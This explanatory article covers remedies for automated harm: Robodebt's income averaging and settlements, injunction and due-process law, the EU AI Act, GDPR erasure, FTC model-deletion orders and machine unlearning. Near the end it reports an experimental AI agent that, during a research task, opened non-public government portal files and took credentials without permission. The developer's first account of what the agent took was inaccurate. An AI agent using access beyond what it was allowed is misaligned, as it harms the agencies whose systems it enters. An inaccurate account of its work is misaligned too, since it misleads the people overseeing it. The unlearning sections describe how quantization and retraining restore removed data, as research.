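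According to Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* mistakenly gives the amount claimed, A$1.76 billion, as the amount recovered.

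### How income averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so someone who earns well for half the year and nothing for the rest can properly claim in the second half. The tax office's records often couldn't show this, because an employer could report a single total for the whole year. The royal commission that investigated the scheme describes how the system used these totals, in an overview reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023):

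1. The system compared the income an employer had reported with the income the person had declared.
2. If the two differed, the department sent the person a letter asking for an explanation online.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights of the period.
4. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received in a fortnight, the system treated the excess benefit as a debt.

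Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December, and then loses her job. She correctly draws a benefit from January to June, when she earns nothing. The system divides her annual income of A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 for every fortnight. Suppose also that, under invented rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

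| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Her real income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on her real income | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | A$150 | A$150 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850. She owes nothing, but the scheme could also add a 10% penalty, for a total of A$6,435. By the same arithmetic, she should have received A$150 a fortnight while she was working, but she didn't claim then, so nothing offsets the debt.

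Another woman might really have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it while on the benefit. She would owe A$5,850, but her employer would report the same A$26,000, so nobody could tell the two women apart from the annual total alone. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

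Officials had compared the same records for years, but had treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting each person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the person had to find the details, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

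### The warnings before November 2019

The government had legal warnings before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that income averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the department believed the scheme needed new legislation. A draft Cabinet proposal in early March said that no new legislation was needed and falsely claimed that the calculation of benefits would not change. Cabinet approved the scheme, which the government expected to deliver most of A$1.7 billion in savings over five years.

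In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact after the department wrote to them, which was another warning. Some had probably moved, since the department used the addresses in its old records. If most people didn't reply, the system would average the incomes of many who had never seen the letter. In a staged deployment with a stopping rule, such a low response rate should have ended the release. The department introduced the online system in full in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots, and by Christmas it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal. The department's staff had previously reviewed that many files in a year.

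People could challenge their debts at a tribunal, which repeatedly rejected averaging. A successful appeal could remove one person's debt, but the government kept using averaging for everyone else.

The royal commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty were apparent by the beginning of 2017. The government stopped relying solely on averaged income about 34 months later, which made the revocation delay about 52 months, counted from July 2015. Most of that delay came from the government's failure to decide, whereas most of the retailer's delay was time spent detecting the problem.

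A group of recipients began a class action on 19 November 2019. Later that month, in a separate test case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

### Ending the rule, annulling the debts and paying damages

Ending a rule changes what officials may do next. After November 2019, the woman in the example would not have received a new debt based only on averaging. But this change alone didn't cancel her existing debt or return anything she had paid.

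Annulling a decision means treating it as though it never had legal force. If the decision that she owed A$5,850 was invalid from the start, the government has no right to collect the money or keep what it has collected. The government decided in 2020 to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* dates most of the refunds to late 2020.

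The Federal Court gave this formal effect in June 2021, when it approved the first settlement of the class action. Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* reports that the court declared debt decisions based solely on averaged tax data invalid, subject to certain circumstances. The government also paid A$112 million, including legal costs. Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the payment as interest, which compensates people only for the time they spent without their money.

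The claimants had sought damages for distress from the start, but they had little proof of what officials knew. The royal commission, which ran from August 2022 to July 2023, made public thousands of documents the claimants had never seen. In September 2024, two claimants, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied to appeal against the first settlement so that they could accuse officials of misfeasance in public office. An official commits this civil wrong by acting unlawfully, while knowing the act is unlawful or being recklessly indifferent to whether it is, and by intending, knowing of or disregarding the likely harm.

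In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Attorney-General Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, said this would be the largest class-action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it. Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. Because the case ended without a trial, no court has decided whether the officials committed misfeasance. Beach noted that misfeasance is hard to prove, but thought the case for it was stronger for the years from 2017.

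| Step | What it did | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| End of debts based only on averaging, 2019 | prevented new debts of this kind | existing debts, and money already collected |
| Cancellation and refunds, mainly 2020; declaration, 2021 | removed the debts and returned the payments | loss of the use of the money, distress |
| First settlement, paid in 2022 | paid the equivalent of interest | distress, illness, other financial losses |
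| Second settlement, approved in 2026 | pays for some of those losses | the deaths, and harm that continues |

Annulment can also disrupt arrangements that people have since relied on. To approve the new settlement, Beach had to set aside the court orders approving the old one. Reversing the old settlement completely would have meant asking people to return their shares of the A$112 million, but the government agreed to let them keep the money.

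### Who receives the second settlement

People who paid money towards an unlawful debt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving further loss, unless their true debt was at least as much as they had paid. People in that exception, and people who never paid anything, can choose A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, with a limit of A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and A$20,000 for other non-financial loss, but no limit on aggravated damages. An assessment could bring a much larger payment but requires evidence, and one objector argued that people in severe hardship often couldn't afford the medical help that would have produced it.

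The settlement pays nothing to people who received a letter and then supplied income details from which their debt was calculated without averaging. Some of them objected that they had suffered too. Their debts were calculated by a lawful method, so annulling the averaged debts does not affect theirs.

About A$440 million of the A$475 million settlement remains after A$35 million for the company that funded the litigation and some smaller payments. In *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, Garbutt-Young puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000. If they all qualified and the scheme paid out everything, they would receive an average of about A$3,500 each, but any money left at the end goes back to the government.

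According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the administrators expected to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to begin paying individual claims in mid-2028, nearly nine years after averaging ended. In August 2026, the funder appealed over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

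Compensation can also cause trouble for people who still receive benefits, because the benefit system might count it as income. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* announced changes to prevent this. Recipients still have to report changes in their bank balances and assets, which can affect their benefits.

### The deaths and other harm that repayment couldn't reverse

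BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the royal commission found at least three known suicides resulting from the scheme and was confident there were others. The commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had died. AAP's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports that, by July 2017, the responsible minister knew of at least two suicides in which relatives had identified the scheme as a factor. The scheme continued for more than two years afterward.

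A royal commission is an inquiry, not a court, and suicide usually has more than one cause, so the commission's conclusion doesn't mean that a debt was the only cause of any death. Beach refers to many documented deaths "connected to" a Robodebt, but he was approving a settlement and didn't rule on the cause of each one. Under the settlement's narrower test, someone close to a person who died can claim if the debt "materially contributed" to the death and the claimant developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result.

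These payments may help a bereaved parent, but Beach wrote that no amount of money "could ever be adequate" for the suffering.

Repayment can also fail to undo less extreme losses. If the woman in the example used her rent money to pay the debt in 2017 and lost her flat, a refund in 2020 did not get the flat back. She may also have moved away from her job or borrowed from relatives who no longer speak to her.

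Pausing collection while a debt was in dispute would have prevented some of this harm. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials neither start nor continue collecting a debt while it is under review or in dispute, unless a law expressly allows it. That would protect people who challenged their debts, but not those who never received the letter.

### Injunctions and the Winter test

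A court can sometimes prevent harm by issuing an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. A preliminary injunction applies before the court has decided who is right, so it may stop something lawful. US courts therefore require the plaintiff to show several things before they grant one.

The leading case is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it could injure whales and other marine mammals. A lower court had held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough if the groups had a strong case. The Supreme Court disagreed, and held that a plaintiff must establish four things:

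1. The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
2. The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
3. The balance of hardships favours the plaintiff.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

The groups lost mainly on the last two points. The Court reasoned that even if the sonar would cause irreparable harm, the Navy's need for realistic training clearly outweighed it. Permanent harm alone therefore does not justify an injunction, and serious but temporary harm may not count as irreparable.

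Under this test, whether the same mistaken automated debt causes irreparable harm would depend on what the person can afford. A person with savings who pays A$5,850 she doesn't owe can get a refund with interest, so a US judge would probably not call the harm irreparable. Someone who will lose her home without that money has a much better argument that it is.

The requirement that harm be likely is also poorly suited to risks that are small for each person but affect many people. If a faulty system has a 2% chance of driving any one person into a crisis, that person can't easily show that the harm is likely. Among 400,000 people, however, the same chance would produce about 8,000 crises, so a group might be able to meet the requirement even if none of its members could alone.

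### Hearings before benefits stop

An injunction requires someone to go to court. Another way to prevent harm is to require the government to hear from the person affected before it acts. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking property without "due process of law", and in two cases in the 1970s the Supreme Court considered what this means for government benefits.

New York gave people a full hearing only after it had stopped their welfare payments. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing first, with notice of the reasons, a chance to speak and to question opposing witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker. Anyone wrongly cut off might lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", since back pay that arrives months later can't buy food in the meantime.

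George Eldridge, whose disability benefits the government had ended, asked for the same protection in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The Court refused. It held that the existing procedure was enough, since he could answer in writing beforehand and have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won. It compared three factors:

1. **The person's interest.** How much would a wrongful loss hurt? Disability benefits didn't depend on poverty, so the Court thought a recipient would usually need them less urgently than someone on welfare.
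2. **The risk of error.** How likely is a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much would an extra safeguard reduce that risk? The Court thought doctors' written reports were fairly reliable evidence of disability.
3. **The government's interest.** What would the safeguard cost in money and administrative effort?

Justice Brennan's dissent shows the weakness of relying on back pay. After Eldridge's benefits stopped, his family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and had to sleep in one bed. The average recipient may be able to wait for a hearing, but a rule based on averages doesn't protect those who can't. In an article from the same year, the law professor Jerry Mashaw also objected that the three factors neglect dignity, because people have an interest in being heard even when a hearing wouldn't change the result.

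### Applying the three factors to an automated debt notice

These US cases did not bind the Australian government, whose constitution has no equivalent clause, but they help show what was wrong with the procedure.

The person's interest was strong when the department deducted the debt from current benefits, which made the case resemble *Goldberg*. It was weaker for a former recipient who now had a good job. But the department could also take tax refunds, and it could not reliably tell who depended on them.

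The second factor very strongly supports a check. An annual income total doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, whereas doctors' reports do describe whether someone is disabled. Asking the employer for the missing details, as staff used to do, would often have answered the question. For many people that would have been more useful than an oral hearing, because the dispute was about payslips rather than a witness's honesty.

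The government's interest was in avoiding staff costs, and the predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The original proposal assumed 866,857 reviews and gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 a review. At a hypothetical A$200 per staff check, checking every case would have cost A$173 million, about 16% of the expected savings. The checks would also have eliminated many of the debts counted in those savings, but the government was never entitled to that money.

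On these factors, a US court would probably have required someone to verify the fortnightly figures before the government collected anything, though it might not have required a full hearing in every case.

The same reasoning supports California's decision to suspend Cruise before any hearing. With Robodebt, it supports delaying collection, because the government could have waited for its money, while the individuals could not bear the harm of a mistake.

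### Laycock's argument and the eBay decision

Under the traditional rule, a court won't grant an injunction if money would be an adequate remedy. The American law professor Douglas Laycock drew on more than 1,400 cases in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* (1991) to argue that courts don't follow this rule in practice.

Laycock argued that money is an adequate remedy only if the plaintiff can use it to replace what she lost. A baker whose supplier fails to deliver flour can buy the same flour elsewhere, but nobody can buy a replacement for a particular piece of land, a healthy lung or a vote in last month's election. Most of what people go to court to protect has no exact replacement, so judges who want to grant an injunction can nearly always call the harm irreparable. When they refuse one, Laycock argued, they usually have another reason, such as hardship to the defendant or a threat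 to free speech, and would do better to state that reason.

His argument is mainly about injunctions after a trial. He accepted that the rule has real force before a trial, when the judge may not yet know who is right. His argument therefore doesn't undermine the demanding test in *Winter*.

The Supreme Court in effect replied to Laycock in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case. A jury had found that eBay infringed a patent on online sales. The appeals court for patent cases normally granted an injunction to patent holders who won, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this practice. It held that even after winning, a plaintiff must show that it suffered an irreparable injury, that money is inadequate, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction and that an injunction wouldn't harm the public interest. The trial court then refused MercExchange an injunction for a second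 time.

So the rule still applies in patent cases, where companies that only license their patents now find injunctions hard to get. This fits part of Laycock's account, because money can compensate a company that only wants licence fees. But under *eBay*, a plaintiff who has already proved that the defendant broke the law must also prove irreparable harm. The law professors Gergen, Golden and Smith (2012) criticised the Court for calling this test traditional, because courts had often presumed that a winning plaintiff would suffer irreparable harm if the violation continued.

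If a court presumes irreparable harm, showing that the system is unlawful is most of what a person facing an automated debt must do to stop it. Otherwise, she must also show why a refund wouldn't be enough, perhaps while short of money and legal help.

### Reversibility and recall in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies its strictest requirements to a list of "high-risk" uses. Article 7 lets the European Commission add a use to the list if it falls within one of the areas already covered and is at least as dangerous as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider 11 criteria, including how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means of correcting it. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights don't count as easily reversible.

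This is close to the opposite of the US rule on injunctions. Another criterion in Article 7 is whether people already have effective means of redress, but it expressly excludes claims for damages, so the prospect of a payment is no reason to leave a dangerous use off the list. However, the reversibility test may do little to separate minor harms from grave ones, since even a wrongful debt that a person corrects within a day could affect a fundamental right.

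The list already includes AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. It would probably not have covered Robodebt, because the Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Robodebt followed such a rule when it divided annual income by 26. The harm to the woman in the example would have been the same whether a simple formula or a neural network produced the debt.

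For systems that the Act does cover, several people have a duty or a power to stop them:

| Who | What the Act requires or allows |
|---|---|
| The person overseeing the system | must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar means, and bring it to a safe state |
| The organisation using it | must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities |
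| The company providing it | must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think breaks the Act's requirements |
| The national authority | can order a correction, withdrawal or recall, normally within 15 working days at most |

Withdrawal stops a system from reaching new customers. Recall applies to systems that customers already have, which are returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. If CrowdStrike's faulty update had been a physical product, withdrawal would have stopped shops from selling it, and recall would have dealt with the copies customers had already taken home.

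Neither measure annuls a decision the system has already made. If a welfare agency recalled a faulty system after it had produced 10,000 debts, the debts would remain until the agency cancelled them or a court declared them invalid under national law. Data-protection law would govern the correction of the records behind them. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, which could help them prepare a challenge.

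Most of these duties don't apply yet. The high-risk requirements were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses, which include welfare, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The authorities' powers are in a separate chapter, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but until December 2027 the authorities will have few high-risk requirements to enforce against a welfare agency. The Commission's power to add uses to the list runs for five years from 1 August 2024.

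## Personal data after consent or access is withdrawn

People can sometimes revoke a system's permission to use their data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, a company that relies on a person's consent must let her withdraw it at any time. But withdrawal affects only what the company may do with her data afterward. Under Article 7(3), it doesn't make the company's earlier use unlawful.

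Article 17 lets the person demand that the company erase her data in certain cases, including when she withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping it. Article 19 then requires the company to report the erasure to everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

### What happens to one photograph

Suppose a woman uploads a photograph of herself to a storage app and agrees to let the company use it to develop face recognition. The company copies it into a training set, trains a model on that set, and gives another copy to a research firm. A year later she withdraws her consent and asks the company to erase her data.

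| Where the photograph went | What her rights do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The app | the company must delete it | copies that friends saved |
| The training set | the company must delete it here too | anything already computed from it |
| The trained model | depends on whether the model contains her personal data | the photograph's influence on the model |
| The research firm | the company must notify the firm, and tell her its name if she asks | the firm's copy until it acts, and any model it has trained |
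| People who saw it | nothing | what they remember |

The company normally has a month to respond to her request, and can take two more if the request is complex. It must erase the data without undue delay, but if it trains another model first, the photograph may influence that model too. It can also refuse to erase data it needs for certain purposes, such as defending a legal claim.

Telling the research firm that a person has withdrawn her consent doesn't delete the firm's copy of her photograph. If the firm relied on the same consent, it has to stop using the photograph as well. In *Proximus* (2022), a case about telephone directories, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person who gave one consent for several companies can withdraw it by contacting any of them. That company must then tell the others. A firm that claims a separate legal ground may try to keep the photograph, and she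 would have to dispute that with the firm.

Face recognition systems usually turn each face into a template, a list of numbers that they compare with later pictures. A stored template of a person's face is plainly about that person, so a company must delete it after they withdraw consent. The model that produces the templates is the hardest part to deal with, because training adjusted its millions of parameters slightly for each photograph.

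European regulators have disagreed about whether such parameters count as personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model doesn't store personal data, so people can exercise their rights over its inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, was more cautious that December, saying that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. The Board's test is better because it depends on what someone could get out of the model.

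The Board also said that an authority could order a company to delete an unlawfully trained model, if that was proportionate. The woman in the example has a weaker case for deletion, because the company had her consent when it trained the model. She would have to show that the model still holds information about her.

### Orders to delete the model as well

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to delete models because they obtained or used the data improperly. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica covered algorithms derived from Facebook users' data, but that company was already bankrupt. Three later orders had more practical importance:

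| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | it used customers' photos to develop face recognition after misleading them about it, and kept photos from deactivated accounts | those accounts' photos, face templates made without express consent, and models developed with users' photos or videos |
| WW and its subsidiary Kurbo (2022) | their weight-loss app collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent | the improperly collected data, and models developed with it |
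| Rite Aid (2023) | its shops used unreliable face recognition to identify suspected shoplifters | the images, and models and other products derived from them |

Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete what they had received, and the FTC banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. WW and Kurbo paid a $1.5 million penalty.

Under these orders, a company can't keep selling what it made from improperly obtained photographs, even if it deletes the photographs themselves. But the orders can't remove everything the company gained. Everalbum, which by then called itself Paravision, said it had already released a newer model that didn't use its customers' photos. Its engineers still kept what they had learned from building the earlier ones.

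The companies had to confirm their compliance in sworn statements to the FTC. Lying in one can lead to prosecution for perjury, a serious deterrent, but an outsider can't use the statement to check whether an engineer has a copy of the model on an old disk. Testing the remaining model wouldn't prove compliance either. Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that training on different datasets can lead to the same parameters. An auditor therefore needs records of how the company trained the model, as well as the model itself.

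The FTC imposed similar terms on the doorbell camera maker Ring and the education company Edmodo in 2023, and on the security software company Avast in 2024. It also changed its rules on children's data, with a general compliance deadline of April 2026. Companies now need separate parental consent before they disclose a child's data to a third party for training AI. Requiring consent is a better safeguard than deletion because it applies before the data reaches the third party's training set.

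An order can also lose its force. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the Trump administration told it to review orders that might burden AI development. The order hadn't required Rytr to delete a model, but its cancellation shows that a later commission can undo a settlement. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, when its five-year ban had more than three years left.

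### Removing one person's data from a model

Deleting a model because one customer withdrew her consent would also throw away the contributions of everyone who still consents. Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a model while keeping the model useful.

Exact methods produce the kind of model the company would have had if it had never used the data. The simplest is to delete the data and train the model again from the beginning. For a large model this could cost millions of dollars, so no company would want to do it for every request.

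Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper exact method called SISA, which stands for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". Suppose the app has a million photographs:

1. The company divides them into 20 shards of 50,000 and records which photograph is in which shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The 20 models then vote on each answer.
3. When the woman asks for erasure, the company removes her photograph from its shard and deletes that shard's model.
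4. It retrains that one model on the remaining 49,999 photographs. The other 19 never used hers, so they stay as they are.

One deletion therefore requires about a twentieth of the original training. If k people ask at once and their photographs are spread at random, the expected share of the system to retrain is:

share retrained = 1 − (19/20)<sup>k</sup>

| Deletion requests handled together | Expected number of shards affected | Share retrained |
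|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

With 60 requests, the company may as well retrain the whole system. Handling them one at a time would mean 60 shard retrainings, which is as much work as retraining the whole system three times.

SISA saves more work by adding each shard's photographs in slices and storing a copy of the model before each new slice. With ten slices, the first stage of training uses one slice, the second uses two, and so on, for a total of 55 units of work. If a photograph is equally likely to be in any slice, the company has to repeat an average of 38.5 units, or 70%. One request then requires repeating about 3.5% of the full training instead of 5%. The company also has to delete every stored copy made after the photograph was added.

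In Bourtoule and colleagues' tests, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records, but only 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures. Dividing the data can also make the system less accurate, because each model learns from a small part of it. The company has to choose SISA before it trains anything, and the method removes only the photographs the company knows about. If a friend uploaded the same picture, that copy may remain in another shard.

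### Whether the information stays removed

Approximate unlearning methods adjust a model that is already trained. A simple one reverses ordinary training for the data to be removed, changing the parameters to make the model worse at those examples. It also continues ordinary training on other data so that the model doesn't get worse at everything else. This takes much less computation than retraining, but the model may still contain information that it no longer gives in its answers.

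In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied several unlearning methods to language models that had learned particular books and news articles. They then quantized the models, which means rounding the parameters to save memory. For unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, the average share of "forgotten" knowledge that the models retained rose from 21% to 83% after rounding to four bits.

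This probably happened because the methods changed each parameter only slightly. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.52 to 0.49 and quantizing the model rounds both values to 0.5, the change is lost. Companies routinely quantize models to make them cheaper to run, so they could undo the unlearning without trying to recover the data.

Further training can also restore unlearned information. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, then tested them on other facts that couldn't be inferred from the first group. The models regained 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy on information from their original training. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che and colleagues found that as few as 16 steps of further training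 could undo leading unlearning methods, though they tested dangerous biological knowledge, not personal data.

A more promising approach is to use the adjusted model to teach another one. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) suppressed a skill in a model, then partly scrambled a copy of that model and trained the copy to imitate the unscrambled model's answers. On language and arithmetic tasks, the result resisted relearning about as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted data, and took 60–80% of the computing needed to train such a model. That is a useful saving, but still far more than the twentieth that SISA needs for one request.

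Even exact retraining can fail to protect the woman if somebody keeps the old model. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, compared language models from before and after exact unlearning and used the differences to extract the removed text. In some cases this doubled the success rate of extraction. A company that retrains its model therefore also needs to delete the old one, but it can't delete copies that customers have already downloaded.

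These later experiments used language models, so their percentages don't carry over directly to face recognition. But they show that a company can't demonstrate that it has removed personal data just by asking a model a few questions and getting no answer.

### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had never had permission to read those files, so Australia had no consent or access token to withdraw. The agent had copied the files long before OpenAI found the activity.

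The agent's task was to research spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. In a statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said the agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics from the portal and wrote files there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. Australian officials said the portal was separate from the systems that hold individual claims, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

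The access took place on 18 June in the US, which was early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to show what happened next:

| Australian date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
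| 11 September | staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| about 19 September | the Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI took 54 days to detect the problem and another 29 to report it. It sent the report to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but he now thought it was "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

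The delayed report was also inaccurate. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but in its statement on 28 September it said the model had retrieved some. The error matters because credentials are among the few kinds of disclosed information that can be made harmless. Services Australia can replace a password so that the copied one stops working, but it can't make source code or a statistic harmless once somebody has read it.

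Kwon agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI's statement named three other Australian organisations whose sites its models had used. The models retrieved internal settings and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and aggregate survey results from Victoria's health department. The material they took from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public already. By the October hearing, the number of affected government sites was at least five, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

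The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so more may emerge. The review covered about 50 petabytes of data and was costing more than US$500,000 a day. The data may contain copies of what the agents took, but it is also the best evidence of which files they opened, so deleting it too soon would leave the affected agencies knowing less about the breaches.

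### Faster notice

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It replaced live internet access in the affected research environments with stored copies of web pages, and added monitoring that it said would have detected the June activity and alerted staff. Kwon told the hearing that this monitoring had already helped OpenAI report another unauthorised access to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

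In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare* reports that AI companies will have to report breaches by a deadline the government hasn't yet set, and that those that report promptly should get some protection from penalties. The government also plans a new regulator and is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by a model. Police had not begun investigating the Medicare incident because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI was not expected to face any consequences for it.

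It makes sense to protect companies that promptly report a breach the victim may never find, since a company that expects only punishment has a reason to keep quiet. The protection should cover the delay but not the breach itself. Otherwise, a company could avoid the consequences of careless testing by reporting the breach.

The GDPR offers a model for the deadline. A company that discovers a breach of personal data must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can supply missing details later. The Medicare files apparently contained no personal data, so even an Australian version of this rule might not have covered them. But a 72-hour limit that did cover them would have required OpenAI to send its email nearly four weeks earlier. The portal remained vulnerable during those weeks, and Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said attackers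 now exploit a newly detected weakness within about ten hours.

### What deletion and notice can still do

According to the FTC, Rite Aid staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because the company's system had wrongly matched her face. Deleting the image and the model didn't undo the search. Deletion also can't make a person forget a file or reverse a decision already based on it. For example, erasing a leaked medical record won't get a tenant the flat if the landlord has already rejected her because of it.

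Deletion can still prevent future uses of personal data. Once Rite Aid's facial recognition system is gone, it can't produce another false match, and a photograph that a company has deleted can't leak in its next breach. Deletion helps most when the data is sensitive and few people have seen it, because much of the possible harm hasn't happened yet.

Notice helps in a different way, by letting other people act where the company can't. Once notified, the research firm can remove the woman's photograph before it trains its next model. A tenant who learns that her record leaked can ask the landlord to reconsider, or at least explain the record to the next landlord before he decides.

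## Published AI model weights and access that can be withdrawn

A company that has trained a model on somebody's photograph can delete that model only while it holds every copy. Many developers publish a model's weights, the learned parameters that determine its answers, so anyone can download the file, change it and run it. Nobody can withdraw the copies that others have already downloaded. Other developers keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send requests to the model over the internet. A developer can end this hosted access within hours, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

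### What the developer still controls

| What the developer does | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bans a customer | the customer's next request fails | the customer's copy keeps working |
| Corrects a fault | everyone gets the correction | only people who install the new version get it |
| Adds a filter for dangerous requests | the filter checks every request | anyone running a copy can leave the filter out |
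| Looks for misuse | can examine the requests | can't see what people ask |
| Withdraws the model | it stops for everyone | existing copies keep working |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the loss of these controls as permanent. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but can't take published weights back.

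Published weights come with a licence. Ending it changes what a person may lawfully do with a copy, but the copy still works. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, which grants an irrevocable copyright licence to anyone who follows its terms. Meta can end a user's Llama licence if the user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. An established software company would probably comply because Meta could sue it, but a fraudster running a copy at home has little reason to, since Meta is unlikely to find out.

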